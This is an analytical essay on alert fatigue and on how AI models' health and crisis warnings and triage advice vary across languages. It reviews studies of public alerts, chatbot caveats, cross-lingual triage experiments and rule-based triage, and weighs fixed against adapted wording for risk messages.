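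Distrust does not seem to be the main explanation either, because the response fell about as much in places with fewer false alarms as in places with more. It fell further where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue caused most of the decline.

This is the strongest evidence that people can tire of warnings for reasons other than false alarms, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The researchers split the alerts at the median false alarm rate, so if false alarms were common everywhere, even people in the more accurate half may have doubted the alerts. Long alerts also make sheltering harder. Someone who has spent three nights in a cellar may stay in bed on the fourth because she needs sleep, even if she takes the alert as seriously as the first.

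Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people avoided between 1,269 and 1,617 casualties by responding to the alerts. That equals 35% to 45% of the recorded casualties, or about 26% to 31% of those that would have occurred if nobody had responded. They also estimate that people could have avoided 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties if they had kept responding as they did at first. These figures rely on the link between movement and casualties early in the war, and that link may have changed as the fighting did.

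People could still respond strongly when they had a new reason to. On days when the government also issued a nationwide alert about highly credible intelligence on Russian operations, the response to local alerts was about 50% larger than for similar alerts in the same period. People 275 km from the front responded about half as much as those right beside it. This suggests that an assistant may get a stronger response by giving a specific reason, such as "blurred vision with a headache can mean pressure on the optic nerve", than by repeating "urgent". But medical advice is very different from air raid alerts, and the nationwide alerts came around major public holidays, when people may have been more alert anyway.

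### Wildfire alerts in Chile

In *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025) analysed the connections of 580,000 devices to phone towers during the February 2024 wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, which killed 137 people. Within an hour and a half of the first evacuation alert, connections had fallen by more than 80% in some areas, a sign that people had left. The first alert the next morning had no visible effect, and the researchers suggest alert fatigue as a possible cause.

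There are good reasons to doubt this. The response on the second day was also weak in communities that had not received an alert on the first. People there may have heard about their neighbours' alerts, but they had little time to tire of their own. On the first day, many people also left areas that had received no alert, presumably because they saw smoke or heard the news. If the fire itself prompted much of the first evacuation, people may have stayed the next day because the fire looked less threatening. Elejalde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the alerts' effect from these other influences.

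### How fatigue changes the threshold for warning

If a needless warning makes someone less likely to heed a later one, the damage goes beyond a wasted trip to the doctor. The action threshold can account for this. Let p be the chance of harm, L the loss that heeding the warning prevents, C the burden of heeding it, and F the loss from weaker responses to later warnings after a needless one, with L, C and F in the same units. C now applies whether or not the harm was coming, because the woman makes the trip either way.

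A warning that she heeds saves pL on average and costs C. There is also a chance of 1 − p that it was needless, which adds a cost of F. Warning her is worthwhile when

pL > C + (1 − p)F.

Moving the terms with p to the left gives p(L + F) > C + F, so the assistant should warn when

p > (C + F) / (L + F).

With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold without fatigue is 1/50, or 2%. With F = 1, it is 2/51, or about 3.9%. In the headache example, the 3% chance of a brain tumour lies between these thresholds, so fatigue alone could change the advice.

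Very little fatigue is enough to make F equal 1. Suppose the woman will face one real danger later, and heeding a warning about it would save her L − C, or 49. If today's needless warning makes her 2 percentage points less likely to heed the later one, F is about 1. If it makes her 10 points less likely, F is 4.9 and the threshold rises to nearly 11%. At that threshold, an assistant would not send her to a doctor for a 3% or even a 10% chance of serious harm. Developers should therefore be wary of raising the threshold based on a guess about fatigue, especially when the tornado studies conflict on whether false alarms have any effect.

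The formula applies F only to needless warnings, so it describes distrust. Habituation adds some harm to every warning, including the correct ones. If that harm is H, and there is no distrust, the assistant should warn when p > (C + H) / L, which is 4% when H = 1. The two thresholds are almost the same, but distrust and habituation have different remedies. With better estimates of risk, the assistant would give fewer needless warnings and lose less trust. It would have to warn less often or vary what it says to limit habituation.

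A listener can use similar reasoning to decide whether to heed a warning. If C is 1 and L is 50, heeding is worthwhile as long as at least 2% of such warnings are correct. About a quarter of tornado warnings are correct, but a tornado that touches down in the warned area will miss most of the houses there, so the chance of harm to any one household is far below 25%. Ignoring a warning is therefore less clearly a mistake than the 25% figure suggests, and some people who ignore warnings may have noticed that their own risk is lower.

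The formula also leaves out the options between sending someone to a doctor and saying nothing. An assistant can tell the woman that the chance is about 3%, that she should have her eyes checked tomorrow, and that she should go to an emergency room if her sight gets worse. If she turns out to be well, she has less reason to feel misled, so F should be smaller.

### What happens when a chatbot repeats its caveats

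Distrust and habituation may build up more slowly with an assistant's warnings than with public alerts. Public alerts reach people who did not ask for them, sometimes in the middle of the night. An assistant usually warns someone who has just asked about the danger, so she is probably paying attention, and she can ask it to explain. She may also never learn that a warning was needless. If it sends her to a doctor who finds nothing wrong, the doctor may still tell her she was right to come.

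Loss of contrast may be the bigger problem, because assistants give the same advice so often. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental-health questions. The models recommended consulting a professional in 85% of all answers, and in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. If 10% of patients' cases are serious and the models recommend a professional in every one of those, the advice raises the probability that a patient's case is serious only from 10% to 10.5% (0.10 / 0.95). The advice may well be right for most of these patients, since many mental-health problems deserve professional help, but they can't use it to tell which problems are urgent. To convey urgency, the assistant needs other words, such as "tonight".

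*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. In *Curbside Chatbots*, which used different questions and models, 11% of answers said that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The first study recommends including disclaimers in all medical answers and adapting them to the severity of the case. Adapting them would help keep serious warnings distinct from minor ones, but putting one in every answer could teach people to skip them.

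There is little direct evidence about how people respond to repeated warnings from a chatbot. Elangovan and colleagues studied 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude with a browser tool that has a second AI check each reply for problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. In the first week, the tool recorded its flags without showing them. In the second, it showed them under the replies and flagged 44% of replies. Users asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of the visible flags and 8.7% of the hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

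Yet 33 of the 45 users thought the number of flags was about right, and nearly all said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. They may have been more patient than ordinary users, because the researchers paid them up to $40 extra to give feedback on the flags. The study also compared whole weeks instead of comparing the first flags with the last, so it is unclear whether users grew tired of the flags or the flags had little effect from the start.

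Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, blames habituation for the weakness of AI disclaimers, but has little evidence for this. In the survey, 52 people read short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small text, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But their average rating was 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and only 3.40 when it was in bold, so the question can't have measured influence very well. Todkar also did not test repetition. In written comments, some people took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and trusted it more.

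Other research is more favourable to constant caveats. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper about a tool for checking AI answers against scholarly sources, cites experimental evidence that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. This suggests that habituation doesn't always make repeated caveats useless. But a short experiment may end before people get used to a disclaimer, while daily users of an assistant see its caveats for months.

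Frequent warnings can also change how people interpret an answer that has none. One participant in the study by Elangovan and colleagues felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Users also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the week with visible flags, perhaps because they expected the tool to catch any problems. Someone who is used to seeing a warning whenever an assistant detects a danger may assume an answer without one is safe. That could mislead a bilingual user if the model warns more readily in one of her languages than in the other.

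## Do language models warn differently in different languages?

Tests of medical advice, crisis messages and general health questions suggest that a model may warn more readily in one language than in another. This could happen because the model misinterprets the message or receives a translation that has lost part of its meaning. The model may also infer from the language that the user lives in a particular country, or it may have learned different patterns of warning from the text in each language. Better translation would fix only some of these problems, so developers need to know the cause before they choose a remedy.

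### One headache in six languages

Wong's headache experiment gives the clearest comparison because the symptoms were the same in every language. Wong wrote the message by hand in each language, trying to match native phrasing, and sent each version 30 times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. Wong asked the model to score the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. In another round, Wong added a sentence telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

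| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0.0% | 46.7% |

When no location was given, the model never told the Hindi or Japanese writer to go to the emergency room, though it gave both a slightly higher severity score than it gave the English writer. In its written reasons, it also described much the same danger in every language, including possible pressure inside the skull and the need for a brain scan. This is further evidence that only the threshold for action changed.

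To check that the model had understood the Japanese message, Wong had it translate the message into English and then assess the translation. The rate of emergency-room recommendations rose from 0% to 36.7%, close to the 30% for the original English, so the Japanese message contained the information the model needed to recommend an emergency room. Wong concludes that the model assumed the patient was in Japan, where people usually go to a clinic first. But translation removes every effect of the Japanese language at once, including any habit of giving milder advice in Japanese that doesn't depend on a guess about the country.

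The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctor or native speaker independently checked that the six messages were equivalent. The instructions to the model were always in English, so only the English runs used a single language. "Doctor's appointment" is also a broad category that could mean tomorrow morning or next month. Wong also had the model label each case as emergency, urgent or routine, but doesn't report the results. If most of the Japanese answers were labelled "urgent", the practical difference between the languages would be smaller than it looks in the table.

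### Does the model assume a country?

Wong found that adding a location in Tokyo to the English message lowered the emergency-room rate from 30% to 6.7%, and adding one in Mumbai lowered it to 0%. These rates are close to those for Japanese and Hindi messages without a location, as we would expect if the model was already assuming that those users were in Japan and India.

But language seems to have affected the advice through more than the assumed country. Otherwise, naming the same country in every message should have made the rates equal. Instead, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 30 percentage points to almost 57, and Chinese went from below English to far above it. With only 30 runs per language, chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 12 emergency-room answers in English and 29 in Chinese.

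The model may have inferred the writer's social circumstances as well as their country. In the experiment with English messages, it recommended the emergency room much more often to people in public housing than to people in wealthier areas. It may also have inferred that someone writing in Chinese from the United States was an immigrant without a regular doctor. It may have recommended the emergency room less often to Japanese speakers because it associates them with business travel or better insurance. This is speculation, and a simpler explanation is that a sentence about the United States stands out more in a Chinese message than in an English one. Wong didn't test a Chinese message that gave a location in China or a Japanese message that gave one in Japan, so the results don't show whether the model was reacting to the United States or to any stated location.

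The rate for Arabic is also hard to explain by location alone. People speak Arabic in more than twenty countries with very different health systems, and Wong doesn't say which of them would produce exactly the American rate.

Other research confirms that models guess a country from the language, but they often guess the United States. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages. The answers depended on the country, as with the legal drinking age, but the questions didn't name one. Outside English, models gave the American answer in about 50% of replies, although it was correct for the countries concerned only 26% of the time.

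In most of these cases, the models gave the right local answer and mentioned the American one as well. They replaced the local answer entirely in only 6.5% of replies. So they usually do take the language as a clue to the country rather than assuming everyone is American, and Wong's explanation still holds in part. In Wong's test, the model has to choose one action, so it can't mention both countries' customs.

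Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when several countries share a language, models favoured the more populous countries. Spanish answers fitted Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States more often than they should have, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. A Honduran who asks in Spanish where to get help could therefore get advice that suits Mexico. Further training to follow instructions worsened the American bias but made the models fairer between countries that share a language.

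### When the model misunderstands the message

Messages in the same language can also get different advice depending on the alphabet they're written in. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organization in India. Many Hindi and Telugu speakers type their language in Roman letters, as in "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye", a question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy. More than 80% of the Hindi messages were in Roman letters.

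The models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The table averages the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3.

| True category and model's label | English | Native script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled correctly | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
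| Emergency, labelled too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled correctly | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Khullar and colleagues report that models do worse overall with Roman letters than with native script. The loss was mostly on routine questions, which the models more often called emergencies or too vague. The models recognized about two-thirds of emergencies in either script, but they called emergencies non-emergencies more often in native script. That error is the most dangerous, because a woman who is told that her bleeding is routine may stay at home, whereas a model that finds her message too vague can ask another question.

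The people who typed these messages in Roman letters may have had different problems from those who used the other script. To rule this out, the researchers took 453 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, and had GPT-4o write each in both scripts. Roman letters still lowered a combined accuracy score by an average of 5.4 points. The language, the symptoms and presumably the country were the same in both versions, so an assumed location or national customs can't easily explain the drop.

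Misunderstanding explains only some of the errors on Roman-letter messages. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and judge whether Qwen had understood each message it mislabeled. In the real messages, Qwen had misunderstood the text in 81% of the errors in Kannada and 74% in Telugu, but only 27% in Hindi. In the rest, it seems to have understood the symptoms and still chosen the wrong label. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer, so these shares are rough, but the large gap between Hindi and the other two languages is probably real.

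Converting Roman letters into native script first raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy, but a prompt that made it convert every message and reason step by step cut the share of emergencies it caught in Roman-letter messages from 64.3% to 51.7%. Using that prompt only for messages the model had first called too vague raised the share to 69.3%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have adopted the version that missed nearly half of these emergencies.

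Stronger models may misunderstand less. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports that the language of the question affected the diagnoses of every model tested except OpenAI's o3, which was built to reason at length before answering. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared Polish with English and found that some models did about equally well in both languages, while others did much better in English. But the headache experiment used a recent model that seemed to understand every message, so better comprehension won't necessarily make the advice the same.

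### What translation can lose

The largest differences between languages come from a study of machine-translated messages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, wrote 100 crisis messages in English and used a small translation model to translate them into 29 other languages. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2 then rated the urgency of each message on a six-level scale from Not Urgent to Critical. The table shows the four messages whose ratings varied most across six languages.

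| Message | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong winds, minor damage | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No label |
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising rapidly | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
| Widespread destruction by a tornado | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not Urgent |

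The model would put an Amharic speaker's report of the gas leak at the back of the queue and an English speaker's at the front. In Spanish, it ranked minor wind damage as Critical and a tornado that had devastated a city centre as Low, which matches no community's norm for alarm. Even in English, it put minor wind damage above rapidly rising rivers. The gas leak's low ranking in Amharic therefore doesn't show that the model learned a calmer norm from Amharic text.

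The most likely explanation is that the model can't do the task. It was the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is tiny by today's standards and officially supports only eight languages, including Spanish but not Amharic. In more than half of the languages, it failed to give a valid label for over a fifth of the messages. These results are not a good measure of how current assistants behave.

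The translations are more informative. In Chinese, the gas leak became something closer to a leak of air or atmosphere. The Marathi version of the wind message left out the request for help. The Spanish version translated "open community shelters" as *abriendo refugios comunitarios* ("opening community shelters"), which turned an instruction into a description of something already under way. Each sentence reads smoothly enough that someone who hadn't seen the English would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

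Ticona and Anastasopoulos also tested four openly available models on health texts about COVID-19 and found that they translated into English better than out of it. An assistant that relies on such a model might understand a Tigrinya speaker's emergency but send her a garbled warning.

They say that people, unlike the unstable model, agreed about urgency whatever the language. The evidence for this is weak. Eight graduate students took part, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. All worked in English in the United States, so they may share some American expectations about warnings. Each rated half the messages in English and the other half in their first language.

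The published figures also seem to contradict the claim. The paper has two tables showing how labels changed between English and the translations. It presents the tidy one as the people's and the scattered one as the model's. But the figure it quotes for human agreement (66.7% of messages moving from Very Low to Low) is in the scattered table, and the percentages it quotes for the model are in the tidy one. The tidy table also looks more like the model's because every English label in it is Medium, High or Critical, as in the examples above. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers averaged the model's labels across 13 languages, which would pull them towards the middle and make the model look steadier than it was.

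If the table with the scattered labels shows people's ratings, only 17 of the 100 messages got the same label in English and in translation, about what guessing among six labels would produce. Yet the number of messages at each level was almost the same in both conditions. The researchers may have accidentally compared messages with translations of different ones, which could explain both results. In any case, the study can't show whether people agree about urgency across languages.

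### Habits learned from each language

Warning habits learned from the training text are the hardest cause to isolate, though they would fit the way models' hedges and strengtheners vary between languages. The best evidence about warnings comes from studies of which parts of an answer change with the language.

Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, asked four models just over 400 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into parts and check whether each part matched the English answer. For the two OpenAI models, the direct answer did not match in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and language. Advice to consult a professional or follow public health recommendations did not match in 43% to 55% of cases, and caveats about individual circumstances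 did not match in 60% to 69%.

So the facts were more consistent across languages than the cautions were. Some of these mismatches may be omissions rather than contradictions, because the researchers also counted a part as inconsistent if one answer left it out. Turkish answers often omitted caveats and professional advice. Schlicht and colleagues suggest that the models had less Turkish training data, or that English and German writers spell out more of the context. The results can't show which explanation is right, and nobody asked Turkish doctors whether they would have left out the same things. The models tested also date from 2024.

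Sometimes a model's estimate of the risk also changes with the language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 judged depression to be less severe in Chinese than in English. The models' Chinese answers also expressed more stigma about mental illness. A model that had learned to associate depression with shame, and to play it down, would produce both results. Unlike the headache experiment, this one found a difference in how the models assessed the condition, before any decision about where to send the patient.

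Developers can also create a difference by accident. In *HerHealthEval* (2026), researchers gave a model further training on messages about women's health. The table shows how often the model understated the urgency when the patient should have seen a doctor.

| Version of the model | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 71.8% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| After further training | 71.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
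| After training with corrected risk labels | 59.0% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

A developer who tested only the English version would have noticed almost nothing wrong, while in French and Arabic the model labelled about 173 of 174 such patients "routine". The model's answers also became more consistent between languages, because it gave nearly everyone the same wrong answer. Corrected labels removed most of the difference between languages, but the model still underestimated the urgency of more than half of these cases in all three languages, and it never asked for clarification when it should have.

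### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

How much these differences matter depends partly on how well assistants judge urgency. Tests of 2026 models have produced very different results, and none of the main tests compared languages.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of its answers to emergencies. It recommended too much in 64.8% of its answers to people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. The figure for emergencies comes from many versions of just two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate check on strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other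 classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in none of its 128 answers.

In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted a sign that the patient was starting to breathe inadequately, but wrote that he could still speak in full sentences and could wait a day or two. As in the Japanese headache case, the model identified the danger but set a higher threshold for going to the emergency room than the doctors did.

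Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergencies to six leading models and found that error rates depended on the answer format. With the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time. When they answered in ordinary prose, the rate rose to 50%. But every one of those prose answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders counted as less than an emergency, and many told patients to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared. In an earlier experiment with another asthma case, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers and in none of the 25 that required a letter.

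This problem also affects comparisons between languages. Wong's model also had to choose from a short list, so a small difference in how strongly it favored an option could have changed its choice in one language but not in another. Scores also depend on who grades the answers. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 0.44 for its health answers in English and 0.69 in Korean, but GPT-5.5 marked the English answers and human experts marked the Korean ones, so the gap may reflect the graders rather than the quality of the answers.

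In psychiatric triage, chatbots tended to overstate urgency, the opposite of the ChatGPT Health result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots understated the urgency of only 5.5% of emergencies, and in all of those they still advised care within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 errors overall, 97% overstated the urgency. The studies in a systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found too little urgency in 2% to 17% of cases and too much in 8% to 29%.

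If a model already overstates urgency in English, milder advice in another language could be closer to correct. The lower emergency-room rates in Hindi and Japanese are therefore not necessarily errors, and raising every language to the English rate could send more people to hospital needlessly. Studies that test the newest models in only one language can't settle this. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 but presented its 50 cases only in Chinese.

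### Leaving the decision to written rules

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* describes fixed rules that keep the threshold for an emergency the same in every language. Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India, uses them for its WhatsApp service. Its clinicians wrote the 231 rules. They also listed 745 ways that patients describe their symptoms, such as *bachcha move nahi kar raha* ("the baby is not moving"), and matched them to 184 standard symptoms.

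On 427 real messages, the new system caught 81% of emergencies. The previous one, in which a model made the decision from a list of danger signs, caught 56.5%. A model that made the decision using the written rules caught 84%, but the difference from 81% could easily be chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from having explicit rules, whether or not a model made the decision. The advantage of not having the model decide is that clinicians can see why the system made a mistake.

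The system caught 77% of emergencies in English, compared with 82% in Hindi, 87% in Telugu and 73% in Punjabi, its lowest rate. Each language had between 11 and 45 emergencies, so the true order could be different, but no language had a rate of zero like those Wong found.

False alarms are harder to judge. In the test, 38% of the messages the system flagged were not emergencies. Since Noora Health began using the system in June 2026, it has flagged 28,535 messages, and nurses have marked 17.8% of them as false alarms. The true share may be higher, because the nurses work under time pressure and the researchers treat their corrections as less reliable than the clinicians' labels.

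Another Indian maternal health assistant, *MATRI* (2026), checks for danger before and after the model writes its answer. Out of 45 immediate emergencies in each language, it raised an alarm for all 45 in English, 44 in Hindi and 42 in Assamese. It missed the most emergencies in Assamese, but it also marked some immediate emergencies as needing care only the same day. Counting both kinds of error, it gave too little urgency to 5 emergencies in English, 7 in Hindi and 6 in Assamese.

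Written rules can still be wrong in every language at once. In one of Noora Health's test messages, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model identified severe hypertension, but the system raised no alarm because the rule applied only to women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies, and she was enrolled for general health. The fix was to extend the rule to all pregnant women, which clinicians can do without retraining the model or changing its instructions for any of the seven languages.

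## Should an assistant adapt its risk language or keep it fixed?

Noora Health's clinicians chose one threshold for an emergency and applied it to every patient, whatever language she wrote in. Developers of a general assistant could keep both the threshold and the wording fixed, vary only the wording, or vary both.

| Position | Words of the warning | What sets the action threshold |
|---|---|---|
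| Fixed wording | Literal equivalents in every language | One rule for everyone |
| Fixed meaning | Whatever conveys the same risk in each language | One rule for everyone |
| Full adaptation | Whatever is usual locally | Local norms |

An assistant that applies the same rule everywhere can still give a woman in Leeds and a woman in Osaka different advice about the same headache, if the rule accounts for how long each would wait for a scan. A fully adaptive assistant would instead follow local custom, whatever the reason for it.

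### The case for fixed wording

1. People who face the same risk should get the same warning.
2. Developers can control the words of a warning, but not how each listener takes them.
3. Outsiders can check words much more easily than they can check impressions.

Therefore, the assistant should use the same words in every language.

Fixed wording is easier to audit. An auditor can have someone translate a Hindi warning back into English and compare it with the original. If the wording is instead adapted to keep the meaning the same, a firmer Hindi sentence might be a deliberate correction, a mistake or a prejudice, and the auditor would have to survey Hindi speakers to find out which. Fixed wording also helps keep stereotypes out, because a developer who believes that Germans like bluntness can't make the German warnings blunter.

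Giving people "the same warning" can mean giving them the same words or the same information. If a Spanish speaker hears *aviso* as a mild notice where her English-speaking neighbour hears a warning, the wording is nominally equivalent, but she learns less about how serious the risk is. Similarly, a hospital that printed every leaflet in tiny type would give all its patients the same text, but those with poor eyesight would struggle to read it.

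Supporters can reply that such differences are often small and that bad translation causes the worst of them. Chinese and American readers rated signal words much alike. Half the students took the Chinese phrase for "unlikely" to mean "impossible", but that phrase was a mistranslation, which a better translator would fix without any theory about Chinese readers. Better translation can't fix everything, though. Chinese readers typically took *keneng*, the climate panel's word for "likely", to mean 50%. To convey "above 66%", a translator may have to choose a phrase that looks stronger than the English one, and doing so already follows the fixed-meaning policy.

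Fixed wording works best for expressions whose meaning varies little between languages, such as "3 in 100", "today" and "an eye doctor". A warning made mostly of these nearly satisfies both policies. The dispute is mainly about the adjectives, hedges and signal words in the rest of the sentence.

### The case for fixed meaning

1. Being honest means trying to give the listener a true belief, as well as saying true things.
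2. The same words can give speakers of different languages different beliefs about the same risk.
3. Someone who knows this and uses the same words anyway knowingly leaves some listeners with a false belief.

Therefore, the assistant should choose whatever words convey the same risk in each language.

OpenAI largely accepts this view of honesty. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models not to mislead people and counts deliberately withholding information as a lie if the information would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". That test depends on what the listener ends up believing, while the other kind of lie it describes, an intentionally untrue statement, depends only on the sentence. A warning that is accurate in English and misunderstood in Chinese is neither kind of lie as long as nobody knows about the misunderstanding, but once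 researchers have measured it, developers can't claim not to know about it.

For most phrases in most languages, though, nobody has measured anything, and a badly measured correction can do harm. Suppose readers of some language misread a phrase by d percentage points on average, and their individual readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of s. A developer asks n of them what the phrase means and adjusts the wording to cancel the average error in their answers. With a small sample, the adjustment will itself be off, typically by about s / √n. It therefore tends to help only when

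d > s / √n.

In the study by Harris and colleagues, the middle half of the Chinese students' estimates spanned about 26 points, which would make s about 19 if the estimates followed a bell curve. With ten raters, as in Terranova and colleagues' study, s / √n is 6 points, so a developer should correct a 20-point error but not a 5-point one. With 100 raters, s / √n falls to about 2 points, so correcting the 5-point error becomes worthwhile.

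Even an adjustment based on a perfectly measured average error makes the wording worse for anyone who misread the original phrase by less than half that average, or in the opposite direction. With the same spread of errors, that would be about 30% of readers when the average error is 20 points, and 45% when it is 5 points.

This argument supports ignoring small differences, but not keeping the wording fixed in every case. Keeping it fixed also means assuming that each reader understands the words as the original audience did. When the average error is 20 points, that assumption is worse for 70% of readers than the one behind adjusting. If nobody has surveyed the new audience, a close translation in plain words is probably the better default.

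### When does choosing words become manipulation?

A developer who chooses the words of a warning for their effect on the listener, as advertisers do, may end up manipulating users. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats false urgency as a form of manipulation.

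The choice depends largely on what the developer wants to achieve. Suppose that after reading one version of the headache warning, people put the chance of a tumour at about 3%, and 40% of them see a doctor that day. A second version leads them to put it at about 20%, and 70% go. A developer who measures success by visits to the doctor will prefer the second version, and it might save some people's sight. But it works by making people overestimate the risk, so the fixed-meaning policy requires the first.

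Outsiders could look for signs that a developer has drifted from giving readers accurate beliefs to getting them to comply. A developer who wants accurate beliefs will soften warnings in languages where readers overestimate the risk, so one who only ever strengthens them is probably after compliance. An assistant can also explain an honest adjustment without weakening the warning, for example by saying "I put this firmly because many readers take the usual word as a mild notice." The warning would be ruined if the assistant had to admit "I made it sound likelier than it is so that you would go."

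A harder case is someone who understands that the chance is 3% and still feels no need to act. She may feel too little urgency even though she is right about the odds. A developer could make the warning more alarming, but giving her a reason to act seems better. The assistant could tell her that raised eye pressure can damage her peripheral vision before she notices. She can weigh that for herself, and she may decide to see a doctor.

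OpenAI also seems to prefer giving reasons to sounding alarmed. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. In the answer OpenAI prefers, the assistant explains that small amounts can be dangerous, that dealers often mix the drug with other substances, and that support is available. In the rejected answer, the assistant begins by refusing to endorse the habit and calls it "incredibly risky". OpenAI doesn't explain its choice, so it may have objected to the moralizing more than to the strong words.

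Adjusting words for effect could also lead to escalation. If an assistant uses stronger language wherever people discount warnings, they will hear strong language more often and may discount it further. Developers who surveyed them again would then find that even stronger words were needed. Developers can avoid some of this by toning down minor warnings instead, which restores the contrast with serious ones. Figures and reasons should also lose less force over time than adjectives, because a developer can't honestly inflate "3 in 100".

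### The case for full adaptation

1. Good advice depends on the benefits and costs of seeking care, which vary from place to place.
2. Local norms about when to seek care reflect those benefits and costs better than a distant developer can.

Therefore, the assistant should follow local norms in what it recommends as well as in how it speaks.

Local practice can contain knowledge about how to get care. The English doctor, for example, sent headache patients to the emergency department because the routine hospital route takes months. Much of this knowledge is not in any rulebook. People in a town may know which hospital turns patients away at night and which pharmacist will look at a sore eye.

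A single threshold could also reflect the culture of whoever sets it. Pourdavood, in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that particular groups of people write the principles that companies train their models on, so the models may reflect those groups' cultures. If a developer in California writes the threshold for going to the emergency room with American hospitals in mind, users elsewhere get American norms presented as neutral.

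The most serious objection to adapting is that some norms harm the people who hold them. Suppose a student's family regards depression as weakness and expects her to put up with it. An assistant that adopted this norm, as some models seem to have done in Chinese, would also tell her to put up with it. She may well have turned to an assistant because everyone else she could ask already thinks that way.

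Defenders of full adaptation can reply that outsiders easily mistake sensible behavior for denial. People in Japan, for example, usually go to a clinic before a hospital, and they aren't playing down danger by doing so. Wong concedes that the headache experiment can't show which language got the right advice, because it didn't compare the advice with that of doctors from each country.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask for the reason behind a norm. A developer can check a reason like "Clinics here see patients without an appointment" and include it in a rule for everyone, but can't do the same with "People here don't make a fuss." A rule that accounts for waiting times, costs and available services has most of the advantages of full adaptation.

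The remaining difference is in values. One person may hate to waste a night in a waiting room, while another may be unable to sleep until someone has examined her. An assistant should respect these values, but it can learn them more accurately by asking than by inferring them from a person's country. OpenAI warns in its October 2026 Model Spec that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides" what that person really wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

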